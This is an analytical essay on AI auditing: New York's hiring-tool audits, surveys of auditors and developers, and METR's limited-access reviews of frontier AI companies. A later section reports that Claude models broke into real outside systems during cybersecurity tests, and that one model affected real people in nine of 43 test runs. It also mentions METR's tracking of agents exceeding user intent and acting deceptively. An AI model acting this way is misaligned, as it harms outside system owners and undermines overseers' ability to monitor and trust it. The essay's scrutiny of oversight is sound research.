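Instructions for the public are still basic. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page listed the three breaches that people can report and linked to an online form that did not require an account. The page still included a statement that the department "will begin enforcement" in July 2023.

Neither of the council's main measures changes what an employer has to audit. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect city employees. The study must cover hiring, but the only feedback it has to include is from employees about tools they use at work. The city could therefore complete the study without hearing from applicants whom a tool screened out.

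In May 2026 Council Member Julie Won proposed a bill to create an office of AI oversight inside the department. Hoodline reports that the office would do public outreach and run an online complaint portal covering hiring, housing, credit and city services. It could recommend enforcement but not impose fines. The bill went to committee with seven sponsors. With a single portal, people would not have to work out which agency handles their problem.

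### How employers and auditors respond

Employers' lawyers argue that the law is hard to apply. DLA Piper calls the question of whether a tool is covered "highly fact-specific", and advises companies to list all their hiring software and record how much weight each output carries. That is good advice, and an honest list might show that the law covers some tools employers had treated as exempt. The firm also suggests having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps the findings confidential. This helps an employer fix mistakes before the city finds them, but the affected applicants are unlikely to hear about those mistakes.

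Columbia News Service reported that some employers have apparently responded by using the tools less. If so, a missing audit can sometimes mean that the law worked, but it could equally mean that the employer kept the tool and gave its score slightly less weight.

*Null Compliance* also points out that publishing an audit with a low ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, and that no federal safe harbour protects employers that publish one. It puts the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. A company that expects a bad result may therefore find it cheaper not to publish.

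In interviews that Gerchick and colleagues cite, auditors described serious difficulty getting the data they needed, and worried that the law's vagueness would let bad actors choose favorable data. Timko and Schmidt hope that the city's promised changes will clarify its expectations. Clearer rules would help careful auditors compete with those who ask fewer questions, but auditors would still need employers' cooperation to get their data.

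Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before they use a covered tool. A register would make audits easier to find and stop employers from quietly replacing old ones. It would not solve the problem of null compliance, because an employer that considers its tool exempt would not register. The city could address this by requiring larger employers to list every screening tool they use and to explain in a sentence why they consider any of them exempt. A rejected applicant could then look up the employer and learn whether software might have scored her, even if she never received a notice.

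## Whether auditors do these things

New York's hiring law lets auditors ignore applicants' complaints. In most other places, no law specifies what auditors must examine, so they decide that with the client. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) still provides the fullest evidence on what they choose.

### The 2022 survey

Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 people at 189 organisations who audited AI systems or did closely related work. They interviewed ten leaders in the field, then sent a survey to contacts at all 189 organisations and received 152 responses. Only 56 respondents had worked on an audit, and 43 to 46 of them answered the questions about harm reports and affected people.

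| What auditors reported | Share | Number who answered | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| They assess whether people can report harm or appeal | 52% | 46 | 38–66% |
| Harm reporting is not part of their audits, or they don't know of it | 35% | 46 | 23–49% |
| They consider harm reports, but not as a critical part of the audit | 30% | 46 | 19–45% |
| They call involving the people most at risk critical | 41% | 46 | 28–56% |
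| They linked to evidence of involving them | 4% | 46 | 1–15% |
| They need access to harm or incident reports and lack it | 42% | 43 | 28–57% |

The same auditors paid more attention to data. About 78% checked a system's accuracy or fairness on training or sample data, and the same share checked the quality of the training data. If the invented agency had hired one of these auditors at random, the auditor would very probably have tested the model on old case files, but there would have been a roughly even chance that they also asked how a claimant could report a wrongful suspension.

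The researchers say that 65% of auditors consider the analysis of real-world harm important. That is a generous reading, because it seems to include the 30% who look at harm reports but don't regard them as critical. Presumably only the remaining 35% or so consider them critical.

The interviews help explain what "considering" harm reports can mean. Frida Polli, then chief executive of the hiring software company pymetrics, said, "You can absolutely send us feedback. But we don't solicit information." An audit lead at a social media company had a reporting system that few people used. Another audit lead, at a technology company, searched for what people were saying and relied on activists to speak up. All of these approaches would miss a claimant who phones a benefits agency and gives up after half an hour on hold.

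Auditors who find harm often can't get it fixed. Four-fifths had recommended changes that the auditee never made, and 28 of 43 could not get a commitment to fix problems within a set time. That makes it awkward to ask people for their time and stories, since the auditor can promise little in return.

### How far to trust the numbers

Nineteen of the 46 auditors surveyed said it was critical to involve the people most at risk. If the 46 were a random sample, the true share could be from roughly 28% to 56%, so the survey doesn't establish whether most auditors think this way.

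The survey's respondents were not a random sample, and the results are probably biased in both directions. People who answer a long survey about auditing are likely to care about doing it well, which would make the results too flattering. But the researchers concentrated on professional auditors and did not systematically include community-based or participatory ones, who involve affected people more or less by definition. That would make the results understate how often auditors involve affected people, and it makes the survey weak evidence about audits like those Eticas runs with community groups. The survey is also weak evidence about auditing in most of the world. Of the 152 responses, 90 came from the United States, 18 from the EU and 16 from the UK. The researchers worked in English and heard from only one auditor each in Africa, Asia and South America.

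I'd be most careful with the 4% figure, which represents the two auditors out of 46 who showed evidence of involving affected people. Only seven of 43 linked to any documentation of their audit process, and several blamed confidentiality agreements. The two were presumably among those seven. Two out of seven is a much less damning figure, though the sample is far too small to support a conclusion. Confidentiality can hide good work. For instance, the consultancy ORCAA interviewed people inside and outside HireVue for an audit report that HireVue kept confidential.

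The 4% is therefore a minimum. The 41% may be closer to a maximum among professional auditors, because calling something critical costs nothing.

### What has changed since

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the survey, so any claim that auditors now do better or worse than in 2022 rests on indirect evidence, mostly about auditors' tools or the companies they audit.

Ojewale and colleagues had collected 390 audit tools by September 2023, including 194 for setting and managing standards and 126 for analysing performance, with some tools in more than one category. (Their text gives slightly lower counts than their table.) Seventy-five were statements of principles. Only six were methods for setting standards together with affected groups, and two helped auditors communicate their results. Some tools let the public report incidents, but fewer helped auditors find affected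 people and work with them. The auditors they interviewed knew that they needed to involve these people, and several worried about doing it exploitatively. The search was in English and found mostly Western tools, so it may have missed good ones elsewhere.

The best recent survey covered developers rather than auditors. Kallina, Bohné and Singh surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025).

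| Group | Developers who said their system affected it | Developers who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

At most about a third of the developers who expected their system to affect non-users involved them, and at most one in seven of those who expected it to affect the public involved the public. The researchers found that developers were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it. With 130 respondents, the test could have missed a modest effect but should have detected a strong one.

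Developers mostly brought in outsiders to try prototypes (42%) or test usability (41%), after the system's purpose had already been decided. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose together with its users or the people it affected.

These figures are rough because three-quarters of the respondents came from a paid research panel, and Kallina and colleagues could not filter directly for AI practitioners, so they relied on screening questions. Still, an auditor usually starts from the developer's records. If nobody spoke to claimants while building the model, the auditor gets no list of contacts and no notes of earlier objections.

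Research on auditing has a similar gap. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) finds that most work on AI harm is about preventing or detecting it, and few approaches involve affected people in deciding how to respond afterwards. Zhao and colleagues note that studies of teenagers as auditors have focused more on showing that teenagers can do the work than on building tools for it.

### Reviews of frontier AI companies

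The companies that build the most powerful AI models now get some of the closest outside scrutiny in the field. Much of it comes from METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of these models. METR calls its work third-party assessment, but does it under agreements with the companies. These agreements give it more access and less freedom than most outsiders have.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers dangers such as misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. METR reviewed that part in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

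Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had the company's account of any incidents but not the underlying records, and nobody affected by an incident took part. Examples that appeared only in the internal version still led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

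METR's terms have varied a good deal within a year. Earlier in 2026 it assessed four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers how much AI is speeding up AI research.

| Assessment | What METR saw | What the company could do |
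|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March | Their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information on how each company used and monitored AI | Leave without explanation, or redact its private information |
| Anthropic's misalignment section, October | The internal risk report | Veto or redact the review (it did neither) |
| Anthropic's automated research section, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other private data | Redact private information, though METR could disclose that it had |

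Access clearly improved between October and November, but the additional material was more company data.

### The incident that Anthropic's search missed

A separate set of incidents shows why reviewers should ask for the underlying records. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

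Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

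Anthropic, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, but it might not have done so that month if it hadn't had to prepare records for an outsider. The company says it has notified everyone affected, though the owner of the fourth system can't have heard from it until at least six months after the incident.

In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe, and added that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks "without major incidents". Anthropic did not yet know about the January break-in, which involved an early version of the same model. The break-in happened during a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But it does weaken METR's inference, because a lack of known incidents is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed one.

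METR does look at individual incidents. In a June progress report, METR (2026) plotted them by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and how deceptive it was. Both are sensible measures of an agent's behaviour, but neither measures how the incident affected people.

The same is true of the investigation that followed the UK AISI tests. Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside an independent report, examines those nine transcripts for evidence about the model. A transcript can show that an agent reached someone's server, but somebody has to ask the owner whether they spent a weekend rebuilding it or believed that a criminal had got in.

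Reviewers of catastrophic risk base their forecasts partly on incidents that have already happened and had identifiable victims. Some of those victims hold logs that the company doesn't, as Epoch AI did. The reviewers could reply that the disasters they forecast haven't happened, so there are no victims to consult, and that a benefits claimant can't help them judge whether a model would sabotage its own monitoring. I think that is right about the forecast, but it is a less convincing reason not to consult victims about the past incidents used as evidence.

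### Can a reviewer that needs the company's consent be a check on it?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The essay responds to a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators' job would include reporting incidents.

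METR's own account supports some of this criticism. In the four-company assessment, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main conclusions. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and says that needing good relationships with the companies influenced how it designed the process and made judgement calls. However, none of the four companies had the right to approve the published report, and few auditors are this open about their compromises. Embedded evaluators would probably learn about more incidents than METR could in October, but if Anthropic ignored them or sent them away, they could do little except say so in public.

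Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. The word "auditing" may therefore overstate what anyone can deliver. This is a serious problem for judging whether a future model is safe, but much less of one for checking how a company handles harm, because an evaluator can already check whether the company logged an incident, when it told the people affected, and whether it answered them.

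### Why so few auditors do it

Auditors in the 2022 survey ranked cost and reluctant auditees as their two biggest barriers, and half the interviewees brought up cost. But the survey covered the cost of an audit as a whole, so it doesn't show that involving people makes audits expensive. There is better evidence in an earlier study that Kallina and colleagues cite, where AI practitioners who favoured public participation blamed its rarity on a lack of time and resources. Cost is a plausible reason for skipping a series of workshops but a poor one for not reading complaints, since an auditor could read the invented agency's 60 complaints in ten hours, at ten minutes each.

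**Liability.** Several interviewees in 2022 said that companies would rather not know about harm. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, said that lawyers blocked internal audits because limiting liability meant "maintaining plausible deniability around harm". These accounts mostly come from auditors and researchers describing how other people's lawyers think, but they fit the incentives in New York, where an employer with a bad result may find it cheaper not to publish. Legal duties can also encourage companies to involve stakeholders. In the 2025 survey, 28% of developers said they did so partly to meet legal requirements, and those who gave this reason tended to rank it highly. Fear of liability seems to discourage companies from hearing about harm mainly when no law requires them to.

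**Client control** is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Eighteen of 43 auditors lacked the harm reports they needed, and 16 of 43 were unable to publish when they needed to. METR's agreements with much larger companies show the same pattern. But client control can't be the whole explanation. In the 2022 survey, no first-party (in-house) auditor lacked access to data or to technical parts of the system, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors. Those in-house auditors still described reporting systems that few people used. Client control also doesn't explain why some auditors had never heard of harm reporting.

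The shortage of tools may be as much a result of auditors not doing this work as a cause of it, since people build tools for the work that auditors already do. Good tools do seem to improve what people report. In the *WeAudit* study, 31 of 45 users said that the structure of the report form helped them express their thoughts and understand the harms, which is a reason to design forms carefully. But a shortage of tools does little to justify not asking people about harms, since researchers were already training residents to interview their neighbours in the 1940s.

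Some auditors doubt that any of this is useful. The audit lead at the social media company had seen "lots of sticky notes put places, and maybe a couple of product tweaks", but never a change to a model, its code or its data. The evidence that it is useful is encouraging but limited. The practitioners in the *WeAudit* study all found users' reports useful, though that doesn't mean they would change a product in response. In a few cases, most of the people checking a report could not see why its author found the output harmful, even though the researchers could. *Queering the Audits* recommends trying its method on deployed systems.

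What happened to the sticky notes may also have more to do with the company than with the participants. If 80% of auditors have seen their own recommendations lead to no change, suggestions from a workshop may fare no worse than anyone else's. One developer whom Kallina and colleagues interviewed had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but found that management cared only about the bad press. In the 2022 survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies don't act on ethical problems with AI without public pressure.

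I think the lack of any requirement explains more than the other reasons do. Asking about complaints would add almost nothing to the cost of a New York hiring audit and needs no special tool, yet auditors rarely do more than the law requires. Competition makes it hard for one auditor to change this. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, said she couldn't demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me", and an auditor who insisted on interviewing claimants could lose work in the same way.

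A rule that applied to every auditor would remove that disadvantage, and many people in the field seem to want one. Respondents to the 2022 survey ranked 13 possible regulations. Mandatory audits came first, telling people when an automated system makes decisions about them came second, and systematic reporting of harm came third. Accrediting auditors was among the three lowest-ranked.
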